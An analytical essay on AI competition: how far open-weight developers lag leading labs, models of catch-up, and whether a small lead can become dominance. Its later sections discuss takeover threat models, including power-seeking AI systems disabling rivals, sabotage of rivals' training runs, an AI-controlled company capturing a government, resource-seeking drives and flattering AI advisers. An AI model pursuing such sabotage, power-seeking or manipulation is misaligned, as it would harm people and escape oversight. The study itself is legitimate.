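The leading closed developers are closer to one another than to most open-weight developers. In Epoch AI's data from May 2026, the best models scored as follows:

| Developer | Best model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 159.4 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.6 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 156.2 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 155.1 |
| Moonshot (open-weight) | Kimi K2.6 | 151.6 |

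The scores are uncertain by several points, so we can't rank the middle three with confidence. The leading developer also changes. Gemini 3.1 Pro outscored OpenAI's and Anthropic's models when it came out in February 2026, and OpenAI overtook it two weeks later. If we apply Raschka's method to these scores, Claude Opus 4.7 and Muse Spark were each about two months behind when they came out in April.

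By September some open-weight developers had caught up with part of this group. According to Mozilla, the four highest-scoring models on another index were closed, but the next four were open-weight.

### What the figures leave out

All these lags compare models that the public can use or that testers have been allowed to try. Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a leader uses its best model in-house for five months before releasing it, and a follower releases its own after one month, a public lag of three months corresponds to a real lag of seven. The difference matters most when the private model helps with AI research.

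Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview shows how a public comparison can miss the leader's best model. Anthropic announced it in April 2026 but gave access mainly to trusted cyber defenders, because it could build complete exploits (programs that use a software flaw to break into a system) on its own. In September, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic, reported that GLM-5.3 also had strong abilities of this kind. So an open-weight developer built something similar within five months of Anthropic's announcement, though Anthropic must have had its model before then.

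Followers also delay releasing their models. AISI dates the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro to October, but Moonshot didn't publish the weights until November, so some of the model's 64-day lag reflects Moonshot's choice about when to publish.

A single score can also hide differences in reliability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed the 32-step network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models had succeeded in six and seven out of ten. All three models can complete the attack, but a model that succeeds 70% of the time has a 34% chance of succeeding three times in a row, compared with 0.1% for a model that succeeds 10% of the time.

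Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suggests in Import AI (2026) that open-weight models can look strong but sometimes generalise less well than closed ones. Anthropic competes with the developers of open-weight models, but results on long documents are consistent with his view. In one test that Mozilla cites, models had to find several facts hidden in a text of a million tokens. Google's closed Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 41%.

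Finally, a developer needs computing power to run a model as well as to train it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Even compressed to half a byte each, the parameters take up 1.4 terabytes, more than the combined memory of eight Nvidia H200 chips. Smaller models are easier to run but weaker. Mozilla found that the best model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the overall leader, and the best that fits on one chip scored 23 points below.

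Two developers with equally good models can have very different amounts of AI labour. If one has enough chips to run a million copies and the other has enough for fifty thousand, the first can try twenty times as many experiments, a difference that benchmarks won't show.

### Can a follower on a fixed budget catch up?

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that developers with little money will eventually come close to the richest ones. In their model, a "meek" follower never spends more than $1,000 on training a model, while the leader increases its spending about 3.6-fold every year. For both, a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing power each year, and algorithms improve 2.8-fold. The follower's *effective compute*, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms, therefore grows about 4-fold a year and the leader's about 14-fold.

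The argument rests on diminishing returns. Researchers measure how badly a language model predicts text by its *loss*, which falls with effective compute *C* roughly as

$$L = A\,C^{-\alpha} + L_0$$

Here *L*₀ is the loss that no amount of compute can remove. With the authors' value of 0.155 for *α*, ten times the compute removes about 30% of the rest. The leader makes its big gains early and then has little left to remove, while the follower is still making progress. The difference between them grows at first, peaks, and shrinks towards zero. If *g* is the follower's yearly growth factor and *h* is the leader's, the peak comes after

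$$t^* = \frac{1}{\alpha \ln(h/g)}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{\ln h}{\ln g}\right)$$

years. This is about 3.3 years with the authors' numbers, or roughly ten with an older estimate of *α*.

Gundlach and colleagues offer mixed evidence. Among models that cost between 50 cents and a dollar per million tokens to use, the best scores quickly approached those of the best models at any price. But among models of limited size, which they used as the nearest substitute for models with a limited training budget, the gap looked constant or growing. They also doubt that the theory applies to models that learn from trial and error or from their own output, since these can go beyond imitating human text. Most leading models now learn partly this way.

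The same three researchers and two colleagues later found that the conclusion depends on the metric. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, consider any measure of performance that rises smoothly with effective compute, for a leader whose compute grows exponentially faster than the follower's. They prove two results:

- If the metric has an upper limit, the gap always shrinks to zero in the long run, because both developers approach the same limit.
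- If the metric has no upper limit, the gap shrinks to zero only if the metric grows more slowly than log log *C*, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. (This assumes that the metric is well behaved, meaning that its slope against log log *C* eventually only rises or only falls.)

The function log log *C* grows extremely slowly. With base-10 logarithms, it rises by about 0.3 when compute goes from a thousand units to a million, and by another 0.3 when compute goes from a million to a trillion. Most unbounded metrics in common use grow faster than this, so the gap between the leader and the followers lasts on those metrics.

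Suppose that the follower's effective compute triples every year and the leader's grows ninefold, both starting from 1. These are round numbers close to the 3.8 and 11.4 that Fogelson and colleagues use. Take first the bounded metric 1 − *C*^−0.1, which can never exceed 1. After *t* years the gap is

$$3^{-0.1t} - 9^{-0.1t}$$

If *x* is the first term, the gap is *x* − *x*², which is largest when *x* is one half, after about 6.3 years. On the unbounded metric log₁₀ *C*, the gap instead widens by log₁₀ 3, or 0.48, every year.

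| Year | Gap on 1 − *C*^−0.1 | Gap on log₁₀ *C* | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 6 months |
| 6.3 | 0.25 | 3.0 | 3.2 years |
| 10 | 0.22 | 4.8 | 5 years |
| 20 | 0.10 | 9.5 | 10 years |

The lag is the same on both metrics, because it depends only on when each developer reaches a given amount of effective compute. The lag grows by six months every year, even as the gap on the bounded metric closes. By year 20 the follower is ten years behind, but this makes little difference to its result on the bounded metric.

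Real followers have done much better than this. Their lag has stayed at a few months, so their effective compute has grown about as fast as the leader's, thanks to bigger budgets as well as imitation. In the example, a follower with a constant lag of four months would always have about half the leader's effective compute, and the gap on log₁₀ *C* would stay at 0.32. The fixed-budget model therefore describes a university or a small company better than it describes Moonshot.

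### Which abilities have a ceiling?

The same ability can often be measured with a ceiling or without one. Fogelson and colleagues give several examples:

| Ability | Measure on which the gap closes | Measure on which it can persist or widen |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Share of games won against people | Playing strength, where better play is always possible |
| Answering questions | Percentage correct | How many times smaller the error rate gets |
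| Software work | Success rate on one-hour tasks | Longest task completed half the time |
| Cyberattack | Reproducing a known software flaw | Number of targets attacked, or speed |

A cheap phone can already beat the world chess champion, so someone who wants to beat people at chess gains nothing from a supercomputer. The same may become true of translating a letter or checking a tax return.

Small differences in accuracy add up over longer work. A model with a 1% chance of a fatal mistake at each step can complete about 69 steps half the time. If the chance is 0.5%, it can complete about 138. Two models with nearly the same single-step scores, 99% and 99.5%, can therefore differ twofold in the length of the jobs they can do. Under the scaling law above, halving the error rate takes roughly 90 times the compute, so a richer developer can keep this advantage.

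Some dangerous abilities also have a threshold. Once a model can reliably guide a novice through making a weapon, further improvement may add little to the harm the novice can do. Followers will probably cross such a threshold eventually, even if the leader is still far ahead on other measures.

In a direct contest, a slight lead can be enough to win every time, as when a government gives a contract to whichever model scores highest. Fogelson and colleagues note that their theorems don't cover such rewards, because the rewards depend on several developers' abilities at once. Gundlach and colleagues make a similar exception for adversaries who search for situations that their opponents handle badly. In those contests, a small difference in skill can decide most encounters.

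## Can a small lead still turn into dominance?

Followers a few months behind aren't safe if the leader can do a lot in that time. AI that speeds up research could make that possible, so some people who expect gradual progress still think one project might come to dominate.

### Thirty years of progress in three

Kokotajlo's 2019 essay for AI Impacts starts from Christiano's remark that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Sceptics took such predictions to mean that no project would gain a decisive strategic advantage. Kokotajlo accepted the premise but still put the chance that a single project could gain such an advantage at 30% or more.

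Kokotajlo compared countries' military strength using Elo ratings, which are used to rank chess players. A player rated 400 points above another wins about 90% of the time. He guessed that Germany in 1939 stood about 400 points above the entire world of 1910. He also thought that several times in the last 300 years, one state could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships, for instance, had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If a 30-year lead was enough then, and everything happens 10 to 100 times faster in future, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough. At the fastest pace, a follower four months behind would be in danger. Kokotajlo says that he is not a historian and that these are guesses.

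One objection is that a project could get that far ahead only by making more discoveries than the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo answered that it only needs to keep its discoveries secret while using everyone else's. Suppose ten projects each make ten discoveries a year, and all but one publish them. After a year, the nine open projects can each use 90 discoveries, while the secretive one can use 100, although it made only a tenth of them.

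He didn't expect leaks to speed up as much as research, because spies would still be people working their way into human institutions. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still built its bomb four years after the United States did. He also didn't think a leader would have to sell its secrets to survive, since DeepMind had lost money for years with its parent company's support. Britain tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but a whole economy leaks more secrets than one company does.

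Kokotajlo's scenario contains an arithmetic slip. The leader's advantage narrows to six months, which he equates with 15 to 150 years of progress during the Industrial Revolution. But if progress is 10 to 100 times as fast as it was then, six months equals only 5 to 50 years. A six-month lead would meet his 30-year standard only if progress were at least 60 times as fast.

### A lead in ideas and a lead in time

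Kokotajlo later found a more serious mistake. In his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA means decisive strategic advantage), he explains that he had confused the number of ideas a leader is hoarding with the time its rivals need to catch up. Suppose the leader has 100 ideas that nobody else has, and its rivals gain 100 a year, so it is a year ahead. If the rivals start gaining 1,000 a year, the same 100 ideas put it only about five weeks ahead. To stay a year ahead, the leader would need to hoard 1,000 ideas.

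The review compares the projects to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. The projects follow this pattern if they keep all their ideas secret and each idea makes the next ones easier to find. If 90% of the leader's new ideas instead come from public research, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars, and the time between them shrinks dramatically as they speed up.

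This mistake undermined the step in Kokotajlo's restated argument where the leader keeps its lead for several years. He had thought a lead was more likely to grow than shrink, because a leader attracts talent and investment and can lobby for rules that hold back competitors. He now thought these advantages would have to be very strong to offset the automatic shrinkage. Keeping a three-year lead through the speed-up would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century.

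His correction is less damaging if dominance depends on the lead in ideas, as a commenter suggested and Kokotajlo accepted might be right. In that case the lead that a project has and the lead that it needs both shrink as progress speeds up. With a tenfold speed-up, the possibilities are:

| Situation | Leader's lead | Lead needed to dominate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the speed-up | 3 years | 30 years |
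| Afterwards, if every project hoards its ideas | 3 years | 3 years |
| Afterwards, if nearly all ideas are public | About 0.3 years | 3 years |

If nearly all ideas are public, the leader still has a tenth of the lead it needs, as it did before the speed-up. Faster progress therefore doesn't create dominance unless the leader makes much of that progress itself and keeps it secret. Kokotajlo thought a corporation doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough, but he gave no calculation for that figure.

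### Companies and states

In a comment that Kokotajlo quotes, Christiano agreed that a major world power might pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily. He also expected this to take less time as progress sped up. But he did not think the same was true of companies.

One reason to treat companies and governments differently is that a company that hoards its technology gives up sales, while competitors that sell theirs can spend the proceeds on more chips and research. If the economy is doubling every year, investors who can afford the largest project this year may be unable to afford the largest one three years later, when everyone else has eight times as much money. A government can avoid this problem by taxing the growing economy to fund a secret project. A company can partly avoid it by selling access to a model without revealing how it works, although distillation makes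 that less secure.

Kokotajlo replied that small organisations often gain control of large ones. He was imagining a company that takes over the US government through lobbying, activism and perhaps some skulduggery, all improved by AI, rather than one that goes to war with it. He usually imagined that the company's own AI systems had already taken over the company. Gaining control this way doesn't require an army, but it is probably slow. Elections are years apart, and a rival three months behind can also hire lobbyists.

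### What three months are worth

How much a three-month lag matters depends on how quickly capability doubles:

| Capability doubles every | Doublings in three months | Leader's capability relative to the follower's |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 0.25 | 1.2 times |
| 3 months | 1 | 2 times |
| 2 weeks | 6.5 | 90 times |

A leader that is 1.2 times as capable as the follower has a somewhat better product. If capability means the amount of research a developer can do, a leader that is 90 times as capable does as much in a day as the follower does in three months. So for self-improvement to put one developer far ahead, capability has to double in much less time than the follower's lag behind the leader.

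Doubling every two weeks would be hard with today's methods. If training each new model takes three to six months, a leader with a three-month lead can complete at most one round of self-improvement before the follower reaches the leader's starting point. AI systems can improve the software around a model much faster, but the easy gains from this may run out. New chips and power stations also take months or years to build. To double that quickly, a leader would probably need a way to improve its models continuously, without training each one from scratch.

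The table assumes a constant doubling time, which depends on the returns to self-improvement. Suppose that capability *C* grows according to

$$\frac{dC}{dt} = kC^{p}$$

and that the follower goes through the same growth three months later. The constant *k* sets the speed, and *p* describes how much being more capable helps a developer to improve further. If *p* is 1, the doubling time is constant and the leader stays ahead by the same factor.

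If *p* is less than 1, each doubling takes longer than the last and the follower catches up in relative terms. With *p* = ½ and growth from close to zero, the leader is 1.8 times as capable as the follower after one year and only 1.1 times after five. If *p* is more than 1, each doubling takes less time than the last. With *p* = 2, the leader's capability would become infinite on a particular date. The leader is twice as capable as the follower three months before that date, four times as capable a month before it and 14 times as capable a week before it. A physical limit, such as a shortage of chips, would slow growth before then, but perhaps not before the leader was far ahead.

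There is little direct evidence about *p*. AI research has needed rapidly growing budgets and staff to keep up its pace, which suggests diminishing returns. But that record comes mostly from a period when people did the research, and the pattern could be different when AI systems do it.

### Attack, defence and delay

A leader also needs time to turn capability into power. If that takes six months and the follower is three months behind, then for the last three months the follower is more capable than the leader was at the start. A cyberattack that corrupts rivals' training runs might take days or weeks, but buying up the world's chips or winning political control would probably take much longer.

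The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein formalise this contest in *The Polarity Problem*. They imagine AI systems that seek power, act on their own and would disable their rivals if they could. Let *A* be the time an AI system needs to prepare and carry out an attack, *D* the time its rival needs to prepare a defence, and *L* the rival's lag. The leader wins if

$$A < D + L$$

The time each system takes to develop cancels out, because both developers go through it. A follower that is three months behind and needs one month to prepare its defences survives only if an attack takes more than four months. If an attack takes less than three months, the follower loses however quickly it can prepare its defences.

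Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein show how to turn beliefs about lag, attack and defence times into a probability. Someone who expects a lag of months, but attacks and defences that take days, might give the leader at least a 92% chance of success. In another example, the lag averages 15 days, attacks 30 days and defences three days (the units are mine, for illustration).

 The leader's chance is then about 0.3%. Most of the difference comes from whether an attack takes longer than the lag.

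The model favours attackers because it assumes that the follower starts preparing its defence only once its own AI system is fully developed. Real developers can secure their computers earlier, with help from models nearly as good as the leader's, though it is uncertain whether that would be enough. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein cite research suggesting that attackers have the advantage in cybersecurity when both sides invest little, because the two sides may find different flaws and an attacker needs only one that the defender has missed. With enough investment, the defender can find nearly all the flaws.

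Being able to win is not the same as choosing to attack. In a second version of the model, the leader weighs the value of victory, *V*, against the value of a failed attack, *F*, and of leaving its rivals alone, *N*. It attacks if its chance of success is greater than

$$\frac{N-F}{V-F}$$

A leader that values victory at 100, peace at 60 and failure at 20 (invented numbers) would attack if it thought its chance of winning was above 50%. If retaliation lowered the value of failure to −140, it would need a chance above 83%. If failure left it no worse off than peace, it would have no reason to hold back.

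Having more rivals also discourages the leader from attacking, because it has to defeat all of them. If it has a 92% chance of defeating each rival, independent of the others, its chance of defeating all of them is 66% with five rivals and 43% with ten. But if all ten run the same software with the same flaw, one attack might work on all of them, which would keep the chance near 92%. Uncertainty about who is ahead also makes attacks less attractive, since a developer that wrongly believes it is leading may be attacked first.

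Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that the AI systems don't bargain. They defend this by arguing that a follower gains little by making concessions if the leader can accept them and attack anyway. They acknowledge that large gains from trade could change that.

### Coalitions against a leader

Weaker developers can also combine their strength. A leader that could defeat any one of them might still lose to several together, so each has a reason to help contain it. This works in many multiplayer strategy games, where players join forces against whoever is winning, and European powers often did the same against the strongest among them.

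The larger the leader's margin, the more followers a coalition needs to match it. If followers' strengths add up but half the total is lost to poor coordination, three followers with a three-month lag can match a leader whose capability doubles every year, and four can match one whose capability doubles every three months. If capability doubles every two weeks, 181 followers are needed. A coalition of only ten can no longer match the leader once the lag exceeds about seven months when capability doubles every three months, or about five weeks when it doubles every two weeks.

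Even these figures may be too optimistic, because laboratories can pool their chips but can't always combine their abilities, just as ten average chess players can't beat a grandmaster by consulting one another. The followers also have to notice the danger in time, which is difficult if the leader keeps its best model in-house. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure even in public models.

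If the coalition shares its discoveries widely, the leader can use them too, but if it restricts them to a few trusted people, it starts to resemble a single large project. Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that a successful coalition would be another candidate for dominance. A coalition might also provoke a rival one, leaving two blocs of similar strength. That would prevent a singleton, but it would be very different from a world of many independent developers.

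### Is AI speeding up AI research?

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI models choose experiments and learn from the results. It gave 20 models eight open-ended research problems, such as selecting training data. A separate AI system wrote and ran the code, so that only the choice and interpretation of experiments varied. At least two human experts tried each problem under the same conditions, with 40 hours of computing time on one Nvidia H100 chip.

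The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert attempt on each problem, with a plausible range of 1.15 to 4.4. The leading models' efficiency has doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. But the quality of their final results has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. A three-month lead therefore corresponds to twice the efficiency but about 1.15 times the quality.

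Jaffe and Sherburn examined 540 of the models' submissions and found none with a component that was new to the literature. The models may be able to refine ideas but not invent them, or the problems may not have called for invention, since none of the human experts' submissions contained a new component either. The problems were also easier to score than most real research. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four problems, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by about half, although the sample was too small to be sure of the drop.

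Choosing which problems are worth solving is a different skill. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to judge pairs of AI safety research proposals. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers' preferences 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers and 50% for guessing.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic, a leading AI company, was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributes 80% of the acceleration to AI. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's records and interviewing about 15 employees, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks were analysed, and fell to 1.4 times when other laboratories'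 models were included.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, describing the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This makes the estimate difficult to check. It also shows a leader withholding knowledge about how to speed up research, as Kokotajlo had expected leaders to do. Anthropic's lead in time need not grow if its followers are accelerating equally, but if only Anthropic's pace has doubled, the leakage model described earlier implies that a three-month lag would settle at four and a half months.

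The assessment changed some forecasts sharply. In August, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, had reported only slightly shorter timelines (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimated that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of the group's earlier model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speedup by then.

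All the forecasters now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They roughly mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They also think China could probably steal the training method, and perhaps the weights, which would cut short any American lead.

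METR's assessment was the largest single reason for the change, so much of the uncertainty in that assessment carries over to the new forecast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured progress had also been slower than in the group's earlier scenario, at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to 75%.

### How fast can organisations change?

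Research could be automated early without anyone being able to use it to dominate soon after. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan consider advanced AI transformative but argue that how fast it affects society will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier compared AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute.

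If they are right, a leader will find it hard to turn a short lead into lasting power. Suppose an army needs two years to reorganise around a new AI system, and its rival starts the same process three months later. The first army will finish only three months before the second, and for most of the two years neither will have gained much from the change. Factories, supply chains and government departments would cause similar delays.

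The argument is weaker for work that stays inside an AI company. The company can use a new model for its own research without waiting for hospitals or armies to adopt it. Sabotage could also avoid most of the delays, since a leader able to break into rivals' data centres and corrupt their training runs would not have to reorganise an economy first. For a leader only three months ahead, sabotage is a more plausible route to dominance than outproducing or outfighting everyone else.

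## Do AI systems with differing values mostly speed up what they agree on?

If no developer can dominate the rest, the future depends on the combined effect of many AI systems of similar strength. Defenders of having many competing developers hope that the systems' efforts will largely cancel out where they disagree and add up where they agree. No one seems to have made this argument in full, but one can piece it together from Hanson's 2008 posts and from *Gaming the Future*, an online book by Allison Duettmann, Mark Miller and Christine Peterson about cooperation between people and AIs.

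In Hanson and Yudkowsky's debate, Hanson said that people cooperate even on the largest scales because they dislike risk, their values conflict mainly over resources that fighting would destroy, and institutions such as property rights enforce deals that benefit both sides. Duettmann's updated *Gaming the Future* (2024) adds that voluntary dealings tend to move civilisation in "Pareto-preferred" directions, which make at least one party better off and nobody worse off.

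Neither text says that disagreements average out. The closest is *Cooperation with and between AGI's* (2022), the blogger Peter McCluskey's reply to the book. He imagines a vast number of AIs whose goals approximate human values, each with its own random mistakes. If the mistakes are unrelated and the AIs have equal bargaining power, he expects them to reach a consensus that reliably matches what humans want. He considers it somewhat optimistic to assume equal bargaining power and wildly optimistic to assume unrelated mistakes.

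### Why agreement adds up

Suppose each actor's effort has a part of size *s* that all the actors share, and a part of size *p* that is its own and points in a direction unrelated to anyone else's. The shared parts of *n* actors add up to *ns*. The own parts partly offset one another, so their total is typically only about *p*√*n*. (If a hundred people each toss a coin to decide which way to push, one side will typically outnumber the other by about ten.) The ratio of shared to own effort is therefore

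$$\frac{ns}{p\sqrt{n}} = \frac{s}{p}\sqrt{n}$$

An actor that puts three times as much effort into its own aims as into the shared one has *s* = 1 and *p* = 3. A hundred such actors together produce 100 units of effort toward the shared aim and a net effort of about 30 units toward the rest.

Shared effort exceeds the rest once there are more than nine actors. If *p* were 100 times *s*, this would take more than ten thousand actors. Each actor must be an independent decision-maker, so a million copies of one model with one set of aims count as one. Five independent developers would produce 5 units of shared effort and about 6.7 units toward their own aims, so today's few leading laboratories may be too few for the effect to matter much.

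### When the sum comes out differently

The result changes a lot if the actors are unequal, if their own aims are similar, or if their efforts don't cancel out. Every case in the table except the first has the same total power, 100 units.

| Situation | Shared effort | Own effort |
|---|---|---|
| One actor of power 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 100 equal, independent actors | 100 | 30 |
| One actor with 90% of the power, ten with 1% each | 100 | 270 |
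| 100 equal actors, own parts correlated at 0.25 | 100 | 152 |
| 100 equal actors, each building its own thing | 100 | 300, in 100 projects of 3 |

When power is unequal, the number of actors is misleading. If *wᵢ* is each actor's share of the total power, the group averages out its differences only as well as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

equal actors would. For one actor with 90% and ten with 1% each, this is 1/0.811, or about 1.2. The ten small actors hardly dilute the aims of the large one, and the world gets roughly what a single leading actor would have given it.

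A correlation of 0.25 between any two actors' own parts sounds mild. But it means that 1.5 of each actor's 3 units point in a direction common to all of them. These common components add up to 150, just as the shared parts add up to 100. The general formula for the own parts is

$$p\sqrt{n\,[1+(n-1)\rho]}$$

where *ρ* is the correlation. Adding more actors no longer helps much, because both totals now grow roughly in proportion to *n*. With these numbers, the shared aim wins in the long run only if the correlation is below one ninth.

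The argument still holds in a sense, because the systems speed up something they agree on, although nobody intended it. For example, if a hundred AI advisers, perhaps trained on much the same text, all have a slight tendency to tell users what they want to hear, together they will produce a great deal of flattery.

The assumption that efforts cancel is the easiest to overlook. When actors push opposite ways on one question, such as who governs a border province, most of the effort does cancel. But if a hundred actors each build a temple to a different god, nothing cancels. The figure of 30 is then just the length of the combined arrow, by Pythagoras' theorem, and doesn't measure what the actors build. They put 300 units into temples and 100 into the shared aim. The shared aim is by far the largest single project, but it still receives only a quarter of all effort, as it did with one actor.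 Someone who wants many values to survive may welcome this outcome, since every actor gets a temple.

### Deals between systems that agree on little

So far, each actor has put a fixed amount into the shared aim, but one that compares returns might put in nothing. Forethought describes this with a simple formula for how satisfied actor *i* is:

$$u_i = x_i + m\,y$$

Here *xᵢ* is spending on the actor's own aim, *y* is everybody's spending on the shared one, and *m* is how much the actor values a dollar of the latter compared with a dollar of the former. If *m* is less than 1, each actor alone does best by ignoring the shared aim. But if all *N* actors agree to contribute a dollar, each loses one unit and gains *mN*. The deal is worthwhile if

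$$N \ge \frac{1}{m}$$

If each actor values the shared aim a hundredth as much as its own, a hundred actors are enough. Forethought guesses that this ratio, *m*, could be anywhere from one millionth to 1, so adding actors could keep helping until there are about a million.

Smaller groups may prefer a deal among themselves. Suppose ten people each value three things: copies of themselves at 1, their nation's glory at 0.8 and hedonium (matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible) at 0.11. If they come from ten different nations, a deal among all ten to fund hedonium is worth 1.1 to each, more than the 1 each gets from spending alone. If they come from five nations, two from each, a pact between compatriots to fund their nation's glory is worth 1.6 to each, so they prefer it to the general deal. Forethought's own version has twenty people, two from each nation, but it doesn't work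 as stated because the general deal is then worth 2.2 to each, still more than the pact.

*Gaming the Future* relies less on common aims, because actors can trade even when they have none. Suppose one AI system wants telescopes and another wants gardens, and both need lenses and pumps. The first can make 12 lenses or 6 pumps a day, and the second can make 2 lenses or 4 pumps. The first makes both faster, but in the time it takes to make a pump it could make two lenses, while the second could make only half a lens. If the first trades a lens for one of the second's pumps, each gets the part it needs with less work than making it itself.

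Neither system cares about the other's project, but both want to keep trading, so they have a reason to support whatever trade depends on, such as secure ownership, enforceable contracts, reliable computers and cheap energy. *Welcome New Players*, the AI chapter of the Foresight Institute's book, compares such a framework to an operating system that lets specialised programs make requests of one another under a few fixed rules. The participants don't have to agree on a goal. The chapter adds that this works only while each participant is small compared with the rest, because an actor nearly as large as all the others combined has much less reason to respect the rules.

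McCluskey doubts that the book's rule of voluntary dealings would protect people. He asks what would make everybody follow it, and what "voluntary" means. For example, some Amish communities object to bright colours on their buggies, while governments want the buggies to display orange safety triangles. Which side is imposing on the other depends partly on whether the road is property or a commons, and the rule can't settle that.

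McCluskey uses cats as an example of a weaker party that benefits from cooperation but can't control its terms. Cats are good at getting people to feed them and take them to the vet. But people also cooperate to have cats spayed, and cats can't take part in the conversations that lead to this. McCluskey expects AIs to have similar advantages over humans. AIs may exchange concepts directly instead of putting them into words, and settle in seconds a copyright fee that would take people days. They might become reluctant to sign contracts with a human who once missed a deadline by five seconds. The book expresses the hope that AIs will restrain one another as the branches of the US government do, but McCluskey points out that the checks among those branches depend on politicians being bad at colluding.

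### What everyone pushes for, whether or not they want it

In an arms race, all the competitors do the same thing although none of them likes the result. Suppose two states have 10 units of wealth each, and either can spend 4 on weapons. If only one arms, it can seize 5 from the other, ending with 11 and leaving its rival with 5. If both arm, neither can seize anything and each has 6 left. Whatever the other does, each state does better by arming, so both end with 6 when they could have had 10. They spend 40 per cent of their wealth on weapons that neither wants for their own sake. AI developers may neglect safety for the same reason.

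The argument is therefore about what AI systems individually push for, which isn't always what they would choose together. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* acknowledges this danger but suggests AI could reduce it. Personal AI agents might find partners, negotiate terms and commit their owners to them, with much less effort than people need. Agents with open code could also check how others would respond before agreeing to anything. This would help most with treaties that each party would keep if it could be sure the others would too. But open code wouldn't be enough to verify that a state was keeping a treaty, because the state could publish its negotiating agent's code and still hide a weapons factory.

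Deals can also harm people who aren't party to them. McCluskey's example is the heat that computers give off, which is minor today but could, with enough AIs, warm the Earth so much that biological life suffers. If energy use grew to about sixty times its present level, the heat would equal roughly 1% of the sunlight the Earth absorbs, unless the energy came from that sunlight. An economy that doubled its energy use every year would reach that level in six years. Every AI system might favour this growth, and adding up their efforts would then show broad agreement, because the total includes only those with the power to influence the outcome.

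Hanson proposed liability as the remedy for harm to outsiders. He compared AI developers to owners of pit bulls, who should have to show that they can pay if their dogs hurt the neighbours. Insurers would then have a reason to demand tests and slow down risky projects. This could work well for harm from a faulty trading system or a car crash. But no insurer could pay out after human extinction, and a court could do little against AI systems more powerful than the state that enforces its rulings.

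Competitors are most likely to share the aim of becoming more capable. The Foresight Institute's chapter cites the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who suggested that almost any advanced intelligence would want to continue existing and acquire resources, because these help with nearly every other goal. For example, a system that wants gardens and a system that wants telescopes would both want more chips. Computing power, energy and better AI may therefore be the largest part of what competitors agree on, in which case a world of many developers would mostly speed those up.

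*Paperclips Can't Fight Back*, an essay crossposted to the forum LessWrong, takes a hopeful view of this tendency. It argues that many different ultimate goals, competently pursued, may push towards spreading intelligence throughout the universe while preserving individuality. Even if that is right, the individuals might not be human or care about anything humans care about.

Yudkowsky raised this problem in 2008, when he asked Hanson what good the future would contain if almost nobody in it valued that good in itself. Hanson replied that he was describing the universe as it is, not as he wanted it to be. As an example of a tolerable change in values, he described software copies of human minds that would be only mildly upset at dying while other recent copies of them lived on. The example shows that some changes in values might be acceptable, but it doesn't identify anything good that minds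 would produce whatever their values.

### What developers compete on

There is some evidence of how competition influences what today's AI developers work on. Raman and colleagues, who found that the leader's margin on LM Arena was shrinking, also asked whether public leaderboards make models alike. They model competition as a game in which developers divide their investment among abilities such as coding and mathematics. Each developer tries to win as many comparisons with rivals as it can while limiting what it spends.

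In this game, developers may end up with the same strengths if they share the same technology, and may specialise if their technologies differ. In one example, two developers are each four times as good as the other at improving a different ability, and each invests only in the one it improves better. But a shared test can also make different developers alike. In another example, two developers with very different technologies both put over 90% of their results into the ability that counts for 65% of the score.

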